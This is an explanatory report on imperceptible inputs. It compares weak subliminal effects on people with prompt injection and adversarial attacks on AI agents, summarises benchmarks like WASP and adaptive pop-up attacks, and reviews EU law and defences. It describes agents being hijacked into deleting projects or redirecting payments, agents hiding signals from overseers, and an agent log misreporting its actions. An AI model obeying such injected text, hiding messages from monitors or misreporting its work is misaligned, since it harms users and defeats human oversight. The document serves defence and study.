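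Later work weakens the idea that other neurons correct the error. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues used nearly invisible image changes to shift the activity of several neural sites at once in a chosen pattern. The pattern still appeared in the recordings when they imitated eye movements by showing eight different crops of a scene for about 180 milliseconds each. They did not measure what the monkeys perceived.

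In that test, every crop had its own perturbation. The researchers' model predicted that no single perturbation would work on every picture. People looking at a photograph choose where to look, and an attacker would have to predict those choices or find a perturbation that works for all of them. The patch used against computer agents had the same weakness, since it stopped working once it moved from its planned position. Eye movements may therefore protect people in practice, though nobody has measured by how much.

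Biology probably explains less of the gap between people and models than it first seems to. At the level of single neurons, robust training makes a network about as resistant to small changes as a monkey's visual cortex, even though the network lacks the monkey's neural noise, eye movements and feedback. We don't know what the rest of the brain adds.

### How much of the difference is access

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate a gradient, but would have to infer the same information about a person from their behaviour. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52% takes about 4,900 forced choices. At two seconds per choice, testing each of 150,528 values separately would take one person more than 45 years without a break, even if every value had an effect that large.

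An attacker's access to the network cannot explain the whole gap between people and models, because robust networks resist attacks far better than ordinary ones even when the attacker has full access to both. Veerabadran and colleagues also had no special access to the network that favoured the predicted image 85.3% of the time. They built the perturbations on other networks, as they did for people.

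However, that network was much more like the ones they used than a human brain is. Images built to hijack one web agent's model likewise rarely worked on models from another family. A low success rate on a very different target shows that the attack transfers poorly, but the target may still have weaknesses of its own.

Three findings suggest that better access would increase the effect on people. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, changes of size 1 changed the responses of the monkey's neurons 2.7 times as much on the last day as on the second. By then, the number of recorded responses available for fitting had grown from 20,000 to 100,000.

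Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*) fitted networks to the way individual people read ambiguous handwritten digits. For 241 of 246 participants, fitting a network to that person made it better at predicting their answers. The researchers then used pairs of these networks to design digits that two people would read differently, and the designed digits did this better than a random baseline. This is evidence that access to a model of someone's perception helps in designing images to influence what they see, but the digits were visibly ambiguous, so it doesn't show how people respond to faint changes.

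Reznik and colleagues found that their four main classifiers agreed with people only about 50% of the time on images built to make them disagree with another classifier, but 65% to 72% of the time on images built to make other pairs disagree. The 50% figure is partly a result of the design, because two classifiers that always disagree cannot both match a person's choice. Even so, a system looks much less like its peers when it is the target, and no person in the study was ever the target. The researchers note that individual people may have similar weaknesses that stay hidden because people are so hard to target.

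How much access matters depends on which models are compared with people. Training explains most of the gap between people and ordinary networks, and geometry and fragile patterns are two ways of describing what training changes. People and robust networks still differ by about a factor of two in the size of change needed to affect their responses, and access could plausibly account for all of that difference.

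If people were about as fragile as robust networks, that would be a serious weakness. The four robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used lose between 22% and 41% of their correct answers when an attacker with full access changes each value by at most 4/255. There is no evidence yet that any attack this small affects people as strongly.

### Attacking a network as if it were a person

An experiment could test whether people and networks respond differently by nature or because attackers have more access to networks. It would give the attacker the same access to both. Each participant, human or network, would answer only by choosing between two pictures, and the researchers would add noise to the networks' choices until the networks repeated their answers no more consistently than people do. After each session, the researchers would fit a model to the participant's answers, use it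 to calculate new perturbations with the same small ε, and test these on new photographs. Guo and colleagues used this procedure on neurons and suggested trying something similar with behaviour.

The number of choices needed is large but feasible. Reznik and colleagues' search used only the classifiers' confidence in their answers, with no gradient, and tried up to 11,000 pictures for each final image. At two seconds each, a person could judge that many in about six hours. One person's choices contain less information than a network's exact confidence, so the search would need more trials or choices pooled from several people. If people's shift grew 2.7-fold, as the neurons' did, 52% would become about 55.4%, and detecting it would take under 700 choices instead of 4,900.

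The experiment would need to test people, an ordinary network and a robust network, with both networks different in design from the model the attacker fits. It would also need the flipped control and a separate awareness test with enough trials to confirm that people cannot see the changes. Participants should label single pictures as well as compare pairs, because a slight preference between two pictures of omelettes does not mean that anyone would mistake either one for a cat.

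The key result is how the effect grows as the attacker collects more answers. If people's choices shift as fast as the robust network's, the remaining gap is mostly due to differences in access. If the effect on people levels off while the effect on both networks keeps growing, the gap is more likely due to how people see. This second outcome would be less conclusive, because the fitted model might copy people less accurately than it copies networks. The researchers could check this by measuring how well the model predicts each participant's answers to new, unaltered pictures. If the model predicted people and networks equally well and still failed to steer people, that would be good evidence that human vision is inherently more robust.

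## What the difference implies for threat models

Models respond to imperceptible inputs more strongly than people do, and whatever the reason, anyone who runs an agent has to plan for these inputs. Security engineers start with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they control and know, and what they would gain.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, or standard set of tests, gives a clear example of a threat model for agents that browse the web. The attacker is an ordinary user of a website that someone else runs, either a copy of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, or a copy of the forum Reddit. The attacker can post messages but cannot change the page's layout, create pop-ups, edit other people's comments or see inside the agent. A successful attack could, for example, delete the victim's project, make the attacker an owner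 of it, or change the email address on the victim's account.

Evtimov and colleagues chose these limits because earlier tests often gave the attacker too much control. Someone who controls the payment form of an online shop can already read customers' card numbers, so they don't need to hijack an agent. Other tests counted an attack as successful if the agent merely printed a harmless phrase.

Subliminal influence on people is a much less alarming threat than imperceptible inputs to AI models. The attacker has to control a screen the victim is watching, usually has to repeat the stimulus many times, and needs the victim to make the relevant choice soon afterwards. Even then, the average effect is at most about d = 0.2, and probably much less.

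### What changes when the target is a model

Thousands of customers' agents may run on the same model, with the same weights, so a text that hijacks one of them has a good chance of hijacking the others. People who watch the same flashed word, by contrast, differ in their eyesight, attention, habits and wishes.

The attacker can also practise in private by opening an account with the same product, putting the text on their own page and watching what the agent does, as many times as they like. An attacker who targets a particular person has no copy of that person to practise on. Image attacks are harder to prepare this way because attackers usually calculate them from the model's weights.

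When a fraudster sends the same email to thousands of people, someone usually recognises the fraud and reports it. An AI agent's user may never look at the page the agent is reading, so they can miss even a visible injection. Hiding the text mainly prevents other people, such as the website's moderators and visitors, from noticing it.

Finally, the agent acts with its user's permissions. GitLab would block the attacker in WASP from deleting the victim's project, but the agent can delete it because it is logged in as the project's owner. Computer scientists call this a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. A person nudged towards a purchase by a flashed word still has to make the purchase themselves, and can change their mind before paying.

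### One bias across many people or many copies

Suppose 10,000 clerks each receive a bogus invoice and 1% of them approve it by mistake. That gives 100 approvals, and chance alone typically moves the total by about 10 in either direction. An unseen stimulus with an effect of d = 0.05 would multiply each clerk's odds of approving by about 1.09, which would raise the expected total to 109. An effect of d = 0.2 would raise it to 143.

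Next, suppose that 10,000 copies of one agent process the invoices, and the attacker hides the same text in each invoice. Only one in a hundred of the texts the attacker can think of works on this model, but a text that works succeeds 90% of the time. An attacker who picks a text at random has a 1% chance of getting about 9,000 approvals and a 99% chance of getting none. The average is 90, close to the number the clerks approve without any attack.

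Private testing changes this completely. If the attacker tries 100 texts on their own copy, and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of finding at least one that works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The expected total rises to about 5,700 approvals. The attacker also knows before sending a single invoice whether the attack is likely to work.

Correlation between the targets is dangerous even without testing. If each of N targets fails with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two failures, the standard deviation of the total number of failures is

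√(N p (1 − p) (1 + (N − 1) ρ))

With 10,000 targets and a failure rate of 1%, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 10 when failures are independent, 315 when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.1, and 995 when ρ is 1. The average number of failures is 100 in every case. A company that knows only its agents' average failure rate therefore knows little about how many could fail at once.

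Real copies are not perfectly correlated, because they have different tasks, tools and instructions. In most of WASP's tests the attacker knew what the user had asked for and could refer to it. When Evtimov and colleagues removed this knowledge, the injection diverted the Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent in 32% of tests, down from 50%, and the GPT-4o agent in 7%, down from 23%.

Small independent biases can also matter when the outcome is close. If a million voters are evenly split, an effect of 0.05 would move about 23,000 of them to one side. An effect of 0.002, the average in independent replications of priming, would move about 900, if the effect is real at all. Either shift could decide a close election, but the attacker would have to show the stimulus to nearly all the voters shortly before they voted.

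### Google DeepMind's six kinds of trap

In 2026, five researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a classification of attacks that use an agent's surroundings against it. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, group the attacks by what they target:

| Kind of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in page code that browsers do not display |
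| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | One-sided or authoritative wording, with no instruction |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in documents the agent later looks up |
| Behavioural control | Actions | An email that makes the agent send out private data |
| Systemic | Many agents together | A fake report that makes trading agents all sell at once |
| Human-in-the-loop | The user or overseer | Reassuring technical summaries that a non-expert will approve |

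Only content injection relies on concealment by definition. The other traps can use material that anyone could read, although an attacker may hide it. Franklin and colleagues suggest that companies might set such traps to get their products recommended, criminals to steal data, and governments to spread disinformation.

The paper reports no experiments of its own, and the success rates it collects from other studies measure different things. In one study, attackers made a group of agents route work through agents the user had not intended 58% to 90% of the time. In another, simple injections made agents email out personal banking details about 20% of the time.

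The evidence is also uneven across the six types of trap. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin wrote on X that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than the rest.

### Where the 86% figure comes from

When discussing text hidden in page code, Franklin and colleagues cite WASP as showing that simple injections partly took control of agents in up to 86% of scenarios. This figure does not measure what hidden text can do, though people often quote it that way.

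The 86% figure comes from one model, OpenAI's o1, in one configuration. Evtimov and colleagues paired each attacker's goal with user requests to make 42 scenarios, and wrote the injection in two ways, for 84 tests. An AI judge decided that the agent had turned away from the user's request in 72 of them (86%), but the agent had completed the attacker's goal by the end of only 14 (17%). When the researchers put the description of the agent's abilities in a different type of message, the rate at which o1 turned away fell to 58%. The other models' rates ranged from 17% to 58%.

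The injections were in ordinary posts that any visitor could read, and they opened with a demand for attention in capital letters. Half of them told the agent to click a link whose address contained the attacker's real instruction. A person reading such a post would see the odd request but might well miss the instruction. The link injections diverted o1 in 98% of tests, compared with 74% for plain-text injections, but the plain-text injections achieved the attacker's goal more often (24% compared with 10%).

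WASP shows that agents can follow conspicuous text from strangers. It has no condition in which the whole injection is hidden, so it cannot show how much hiding adds to an attack's success. Franklin and colleagues also cite a more relevant study, in which instructions hidden in the code of 280 web pages changed between 15% and 29% of the models' summaries, depending on the model.

WASP may also understate the danger. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent could finish one of the standard tasks without reading the injected post, whose default title was "A note from a gentleman thief". The paper's stronger version of the test uses titles that match the post's content and a task that requires the agent to read it.

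Evtimov and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 86% and 17% to weak agents, and call this "security by incompetence". Hijacked agents clicked the wrong things or returned to the user's task before finishing the attacker's. Agents have become far more capable since, so this accidental protection has probably shrunk, although developers have also trained newer models to resist injections.

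### Influence that people can see

The weak results for subliminal stimuli are a good reason to worry less about AI systems steering people with words or images they never notice. Persuasion, deception and flattery work through things people do perceive, so these results don't make them less of a concern.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, randomly recruited laypeople shifted agreement by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real money for a charity.

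The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

Visible persuasion can also last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained a month later. It can change actions as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. That is a d of at least 0.28, whatever share would have signed anyway, and is above the upper bound of 0.2 for unseen stimuli. These participants were in a paid survey, though, and the paper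 notes that it may be hard to get people to engage as much elsewhere.

An attacker who wants to influence people through AI can combine the two routes, using hidden input to make a model show people a visible lie. Franklin and colleagues describe an incident report in which invisible text made a summarising tool present ransomware commands to its users as instructions for fixing a problem.

### Could an optimised stimulus do better?

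If an AI system optimised a stimulus to affect people, as attackers optimise images to affect models, the effect might be stronger than any in the published experiments.

A large online service could search for such a stimulus quickly. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52% takes about 4,900 choices per stimulus, so a service that recorded five million choices a day could test about 1,000 stimuli a day. The gain would depend on how widely the stimuli's true effects vary. If they varied with a standard deviation of d = 0.05, which is only a guess, the best of 1,000 would be about 0.16 above the average. A search that combined the best parts of several stimuli might find something stronger.

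The monkey experiments give this possibility some support, because a better model of the neurons made the image changes more effective. But so little of a masked word gets past the mask that the optimiser would have little signal to strengthen, and nobody has shown that optimisation overcomes this. A company with enough control over people's screens to run the search could also just show them arguments, which already work. An unseen stimulus would be worth the effort mainly to someone who needed to keep the influence secret.

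### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for protecting people from manipulation by AI and for protecting AI systems from manipulated inputs. To protect people, Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if certain conditions hold. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

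The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, set out four conditions that must all hold:

- Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
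- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The guidelines use "subliminal" more broadly than psychologists do. Their examples include flashed images and quiet spoken messages, but also drawing someone's attention away from other content or altering their sense of time. One example covers stimuli that human senses cannot detect, which, taken literally, could not influence anyone.

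The evidence on people suggests that true subliminal techniques would seldom meet all the conditions of the EU AI Act's prohibition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that material distortion means a substantial impact rather than a minor influence. A company that flashed a drink's name at shoppers might intend a large effect, but it would be unlikely to cause significant harm. A separate EU directive already prohibits subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising.

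The ban probably matters more for manipulation and deception, which the European Parliament added to the original proposal. It can apply even if nobody intended the system to manipulate people. Open persuasion with accurate information remains lawful, so the ban would not stop a political campaign from using a chatbot to persuade people this way.

The European Commission also warns that brain-computer interfaces and virtual reality could make subliminal manipulation more sophisticated, which resembles the argument about optimised stimuli. But its example is a game whose headgear reads brain activity to infer private information, such as bank details, which is a different danger from steering someone's choices.

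Article 5(1)(a) does not seem to cover a web page that hijacks an agent with hidden text, because the page is not an AI system and the text distorts the behaviour of software, not of a person. The relevant rule is Article 15, which places duties on the makers of the systems under attack. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the official text, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against manipulated training data and against adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection is not listed by name, but the general requirement appears broad enough to include it.

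This duty applies only to high-risk systems, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that agents do not necessarily count as high-risk. A system generally qualifies if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products or works in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that shops or manages email could fall outside both groups. The high-risk duties will begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

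Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's concepts of accuracy, consistency and robustness fit agents poorly. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in Article 15 and Article 55, the corresponding rule for general-purpose models. An agent outside the high-risk category may still benefit from duties on the company that supplies its underlying model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such companies includes extensive cybersecurity measures.

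The law therefore does not match the evidence. The EU has banned subliminal techniques aimed at people since early 2025, although their effects are weak at best. Manipulated inputs can control some models almost completely, but the EU's explicit duty to resist them will not begin until the end of 2027 and may never apply to many agents. The ban places little burden on honest companies, so the mismatch is a stronger argument for protecting agents sooner than for dropping the ban.

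### Catastrophes that depend on hidden inputs

Many agents can fail together without a hidden input. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a large automated sell order set off a spiral among trading programs reacting to the same public prices. Franklin and colleagues imagine an attacker using a fake financial report to set off a similar spiral among AI agents. The attack could work even if human traders saw the report, though hiding it from them might delay a correction. They call the evidence for such failures among today's agents preliminary, and much of it comes from markets and game theory.

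There is more direct evidence for spread from agent to agent. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers put one adversarial image into the memory of a single agent. The agents interacted in pairs and passed the image on until almost all of them misbehaved. If every affected agent passed such an image to one new agent per round, it would reach a million agents in 20 rounds. This scenario does rely on an altered image, but the image must work on each agent it reaches. Since such images seldom transfer well between model families, a population of agents built on different model families would probably slow or stop the spread.

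Agents might also hide signals in their messages to each other, which would undermine any oversight that relies on those messages. For this to work, the sender has to be able to hide a signal, the receiver has to recognise and decode it, and both need a reason to cooperate, such as an attacker's instruction or a goal of their own.

Current evidence supports only parts of this. Some models can decode invisible characters, but they seldom follow the hidden message without hints. Subliminal learning is poorly suited to sending signals to a model in use, because the teacher model's number lists affected the student model only when it was trained on them, not when they were placed in its prompt.

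Agents may not need secret messages to cooperate against people's interests. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by monitoring public information, without exchanging messages. A person could read every input and not realise that the programs were colluding.

An attacker could also split a harmful instruction into harmless-looking pieces and put them in different emails or web pages, so that the instruction takes effect when several agents combine their findings. Franklin and colleagues call this "more hypothetical". The closest results they cite concern backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when several trigger phrases appear together. Ordinary agents would have no such backdoor unless someone had tampered with their models.

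A developer could unknowingly pass a harmful trait from one model to its successor through training data, and this scenario depends on imperceptibility more than any other. Experiments on subliminal learning are fairly strong laboratory evidence that this can happen, though nobody has yet shown it causing a disaster. The two models usually need the same starting weights, so it is more likely to happen within one company than between competitors.

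Hackenburg and colleagues raise the danger that an AI system with harmful goals could persuade its auditors without any hidden input. Their results make this more plausible for text conversations. But their participants discussed public policy for about a quarter of an hour, whereas an auditor could take days to check an AI system's claims and could refuse to discuss them with the system.

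## How people can oversee what an agent takes in

Companies often have a person check an agent's work, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But the person can check only what a screen displays. When someone reads a web page and approves it for an agent, the model may receive something different from what that person read.

Suppose a company's agent handles invoices. When an invoice for €18,400 arrives, the agent opens the supplier's web page, summarises it, judges whether the supplier looks genuine and prepares the payment. A clerk then approves or rejects the payment. An attacker who controls part of the page could influence the agent in several ways without the clerk noticing:

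| What the attacker changes | What the clerk sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| A comment in the page's code | Nothing | A sentence giving the supplier's "new" bank account |
| The colours of the logo, by a few steps each | The usual logo | Pixel values calculated to make it report that account |
| The wording of the company history | Ordinary prose | Many small cues that make "genuine" a likelier answer |

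This case is invented, but researchers have tested countermeasures that bear on each part of it.

### Showing the reviewer what the model received

The most direct remedy is to show the clerk the model's actual input, including invisible characters, the text software extracted from the page, and each image after resizing. This works best against text that isn't displayed. The clerk would see the comment about the new account and could ask why the supplier had hidden it.

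Software can mark the differences between the two versions. Khodayari and colleagues used an automated browser to check whether injections in a page's text were visible to people, and a review tool could run the same checks on every passage. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes PhantomLint, a detector that looks for such mismatches in PDFs and web pages. The paper also describes altered fonts that display one character while software extracts another. With such a font, the clerk could see the correct account number while the model received different digits.

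Images need the same care. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits in which instructions in a picture became visible only after software shrank it, so a clerk who saw only the full-size picture would miss them.

The main drawback is the time review takes. Ordinary pages contain a lot of harmless undisplayed text, and long records are hard to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that displays its plan, its actions and screenshots. Many found the record repetitive or too long. When the task was to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. These were ordinary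 mistakes that nobody had tried to conceal.

The log can also be wrong. When one participant ordered food, the log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Software should therefore display the model's input by copying it directly, since a hijacked agent could misreport what it read.

Even a perfect copy of what the model received would not expose the other two attacks. The altered logo would still look like the logo to the clerk, though comparing it with a clean version would reveal the change, if the company had one. The company history was already fully visible, so the clerk would see nothing new in the copy.

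### Giving the model only what a person would see

The company can instead remove whatever the clerk would not see. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes a filter that removes the hidden and off-screen parts of a page and keeps the visible text. Another step removes certain invisible characters and replaces look-alike ones. Such a filter should delete the comment about the new account before the model reads the page.

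Removing the invisible characters that duplicate those on an English keyboard has few drawbacks, though Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns in *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales may then reach the model as plain black flags. In some programming languages, removing one hidden character can join the fragments on either side into a new hidden character, so AWS recommends repeating the process until nothing changes. Cisco points out that blocking this group of characters leaves other ways of hiding text.

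Blocking every invisible character would damage ordinary text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep some letters from joining, and many emojis use another to combine several symbols into one.

Accessibility text is harder to filter. Website authors write image descriptions and button labels for screen readers to read aloud to blind users, and most sighted visitors never see them. If a filter deletes this text, an agent may not know what an icon with no visible label does, and an agent working for a blind person would lose text that person relies on. "What a person would see" therefore depends on the person. A company could keep the descriptions and show them to the reviewer, but an attacker could then use them to pass text to the agent.

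Another option is to give the model a screenshot of the page. This removes comments, invisible characters and the effect of altered fonts, but the model still receives the altered logo and may receive text too faint for the clerk to notice. Software can also misread a digit in a screenshot, which matters for an account number.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a defence that looks similar but filters nothing. It turns text that software has already extracted into an image of black letters on a white background, so white text from a web page would become readable. This is meant to make the model less likely to obey the text, and converting the text to synthetic speech reportedly works about as well. The software usually can't identify which material an attacker controls, so it converts everything the agent's tools return.

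Another study of this approach, *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026), calls the protection "conditional" in its subtitle. It tests whether a model carries out commands planted in the document and whether it can still answer questions about the document. The second test is needed because a model that can't read the page would ignore the planted commands but be of little use to the clerk.

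None of these filters would change the effect of the reworded company history, which is visible by design.

### Disturbing the signal

Perturbations and cues depend on exact pixel values or wordings, so a defender can try to disrupt them by compressing images, paraphrasing text, or averaging the model's answers over several versions of the input. These methods do little against an undisplayed instruction, because they usually preserve its meaning. For example, a paraphrase of "the supplier has a new bank account" can still lead the model to use the new account.

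Boix-Adsera and Tessler list paraphrasing and averaging among possible defences against stacked cues. But when they paraphrased the text around their animal lists, the animals' effects persisted, so an effective defence would rewrite the cues as well.

A full rewrite, which replaces each sentence with a randomly chosen paraphrase, might undo an attacker's choice of wording. By a rough calculation for the 20-sentence story, the strongest combination of paraphrases shifts the log-odds by about 31σ from the average, where σ is the typical spread of one sentence's paraphrases. After the rewrite, only random variation of about 4.5σ would remain.

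A real paraphrase probably keeps some of the original's effect. If it kept 30%, about 9σ of the attacker's push would remain, still twice the random variation. Averaging the model's answers over nine paraphrases would reduce the random variation to 1.5σ but leave the 9σ almost unchanged, because every paraphrase would keep that bias.

How well rewriting removes a cue also depends on the type of cue. A spelling checker can remove almost all typos, but no faithful paraphrase can remove the animals from a list of animals. In the payment case, rewriting the company history should weaken cues in its style, but it would do less against cues in the attacker's choice of which towns, products or anniversaries to mention.

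Rewriting can also introduce errors, such as a changed payment term. The company would therefore want to keep names, dates and amounts exact, but an attacker could then put cues in those. If a model does the paraphrasing, it may follow a hidden instruction in the attacker's page.

Compression has similar limits. WebMirage, the attack on product photos, usually still worked after compression, and an attacker who expects compression can allow for it when calculating the perturbation. Stronger blurring would disturb more perturbations but would also make small print harder to read.

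### Detectors and attackers who adapt

A detector could in principle catch any of these inputs, but developers often test detectors on a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can keep changing the page until the detector no longer flags it. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark that measures the difference in detectors' performance against fixed and adaptive attacks.

The researchers placed pop-ups on copies of pages from ten websites. Each pop-up showed an ordinary request, such as to sign in again or confirm that the visitor was human. Its button led to a fake sign-in page, a request for permissions or a file download. The button's destination was in the page's code but not visible on the screen. An attack succeeded if the agent typed something into the fake sign-in page, granted the permissions or requested the file before any alarm was raised.

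The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked but had no access to its weights. For each page, a language model had up to ten attempts to improve the pop-up, revising its wording and appearance in response to feedback from the defence. The researchers then tested the best version three more times. They used "browser-use" agents, which receive a screenshot and a list of the page's clickable elements, and "computer-use" agents, which receive only the screenshot.

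The table shows the defences that initially helped most, and one that hardly helped at all:

| Defence and agent | Success of fixed attack | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Examples of safe reasoning, computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction, browser-use | 70.4% | 74.1% |
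| WARD-2B, browser-use | 87.0% | 92.0% |

Across all the defences, adapted attacks succeeded 91.99% of the time on browser-use agents and 91.87% on computer-use agents, compared with averages of about 81% and 78% for fixed attacks. Without any defence, fixed attacks succeeded 89.3% and 92.0% of the time, so adapted attacks worked about as well on defended agents as fixed attacks did on undefended ones.

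Both types of agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and a stronger agent might refuse more of these requests. The benchmark also excluded pixel perturbations. Some of the same defences do block careless attackers, since they stopped nearly all of an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the attacker's request.

SnapGuard failed partly because its alarms depended mostly on the screenshot's measured visual complexity, and the attacker could change the page's appearance. DeAction uses a model to check whether the agent's next action fits the user's task. In this benchmark, that model was also Qwen3-VL-8B, so a notice that led the agent to sign in again could easily mislead the guard too.

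Using a different model for the guard may not be enough. Pop-ups adapted on Qwen had average success rates between 83.9% and 94.7% when Zhang and colleagues tried them on agents built on two other models. Evidently, the same plausible requests work on different models. A neural network that detects perturbations may rely on fragile patterns much like the agent's, although perturbations usually transfer less well between model families. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which detectors largely failed on imperceptible perturbations and on attacks that contained no explicit instruction.

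A detector can also lack the information it needs. One that processes only screenshots would detect the button but not where it led. In the payment case, it would miss the comment in the code.

Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD-2B further on their attack pages, and it caught every one of them. But it also flagged far more harmless pop-ups: the rate rose from 1.1% to 76.7% with browser-use agents and from 1.1% to 38.9% with computer-use agents. They did not test it on new attack pages adapted to the retrained detector.

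False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 supplier pages are malicious and a detector catches all ten. With a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, it would also flag about 110 harmless pages, so one alarm in 12 would be real. With a rate of 38.9%, it would flag nearly 3,900 harmless pages, and a clerk would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Limiting what the input can cause

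A company can also limit what the agent can do, on the assumption that some malicious input will get through. This can protect against all three kinds of imperceptible input because it does not depend on anyone noticing the input.

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* lists three ways to separate instructions from data: marking where untrusted material begins and ends, sending the user's request and the data in separate fields, and training the model to prioritize instructions from trusted sources. The model still reads everything, so these measures reduce the risk without eliminating it. They also offer little protection against cues, because cues are not instructions.

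Restricting permissions is more dependable. The agent that reads the supplier's page could have permission only to write a summary, while ordinary software takes the account number from the company's own records. The hidden comment and the altered logo could then distort the summary but not redirect the money. An employee would have to phone the supplier on a number already on file before changing an account number. The call would delay some genuine changes, and these measures would not help with a new supplier, for whom the company has no records. The reworded history could still persuade the agent that a bogus new supplier was genuine.

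Microsoft advises companies to run computer-use agents in isolated environments and to validate instructions before the agents carry them out. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and other reversible steps where possible, with stricter checks for actions that could do more harm. The agent could schedule payment of the €18,400 invoice for the next day, which would leave time to cancel it.

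Simple permission rules can miss harm that builds up over several allowed steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy individual invoice entries into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. Each part of the request looks acceptable because the agent is allowed to use email and the auditor is an approved recipient.

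Their system catches this by recording where each file came from. If the agent makes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the record L of its origins must contain all of theirs:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The file for the auditor therefore keeps its link to the individual entries, whatever the agent names the file. Before an important action, the system compares this record with the user's restrictions. It blocks the action if it finds a violation or the record is incomplete.

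In tests, the system detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden steps. When it could block them, the share of runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss in legitimate work. The rule is deliberately cautious, so a file inherits an input's origins even if the agent copied nothing from that input. The rule depends on the user stating the right restriction.

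The same idea works for the payment case. If an account number came only from the supplier's web page, the system can block the payment without judging whether the page looks suspicious.

### Reviewing actions instead of inputs

The clerk can also ignore the web page and check the payment itself. This can catch the effects of any kind of hidden input if the harm is visible in the proposed action. Evidence from 2026 suggests that people often miss the harm.

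Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays:

| What the display contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
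| The same facts, arranged to explain the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Participants who saw more information were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. They also rejected slightly more legitimate requests, so they may have become more suspicious too, but the measure d′, which allows for this, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the consequence display.

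Most of the improvement came from the additional information. The consequence display's advantage over the log was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

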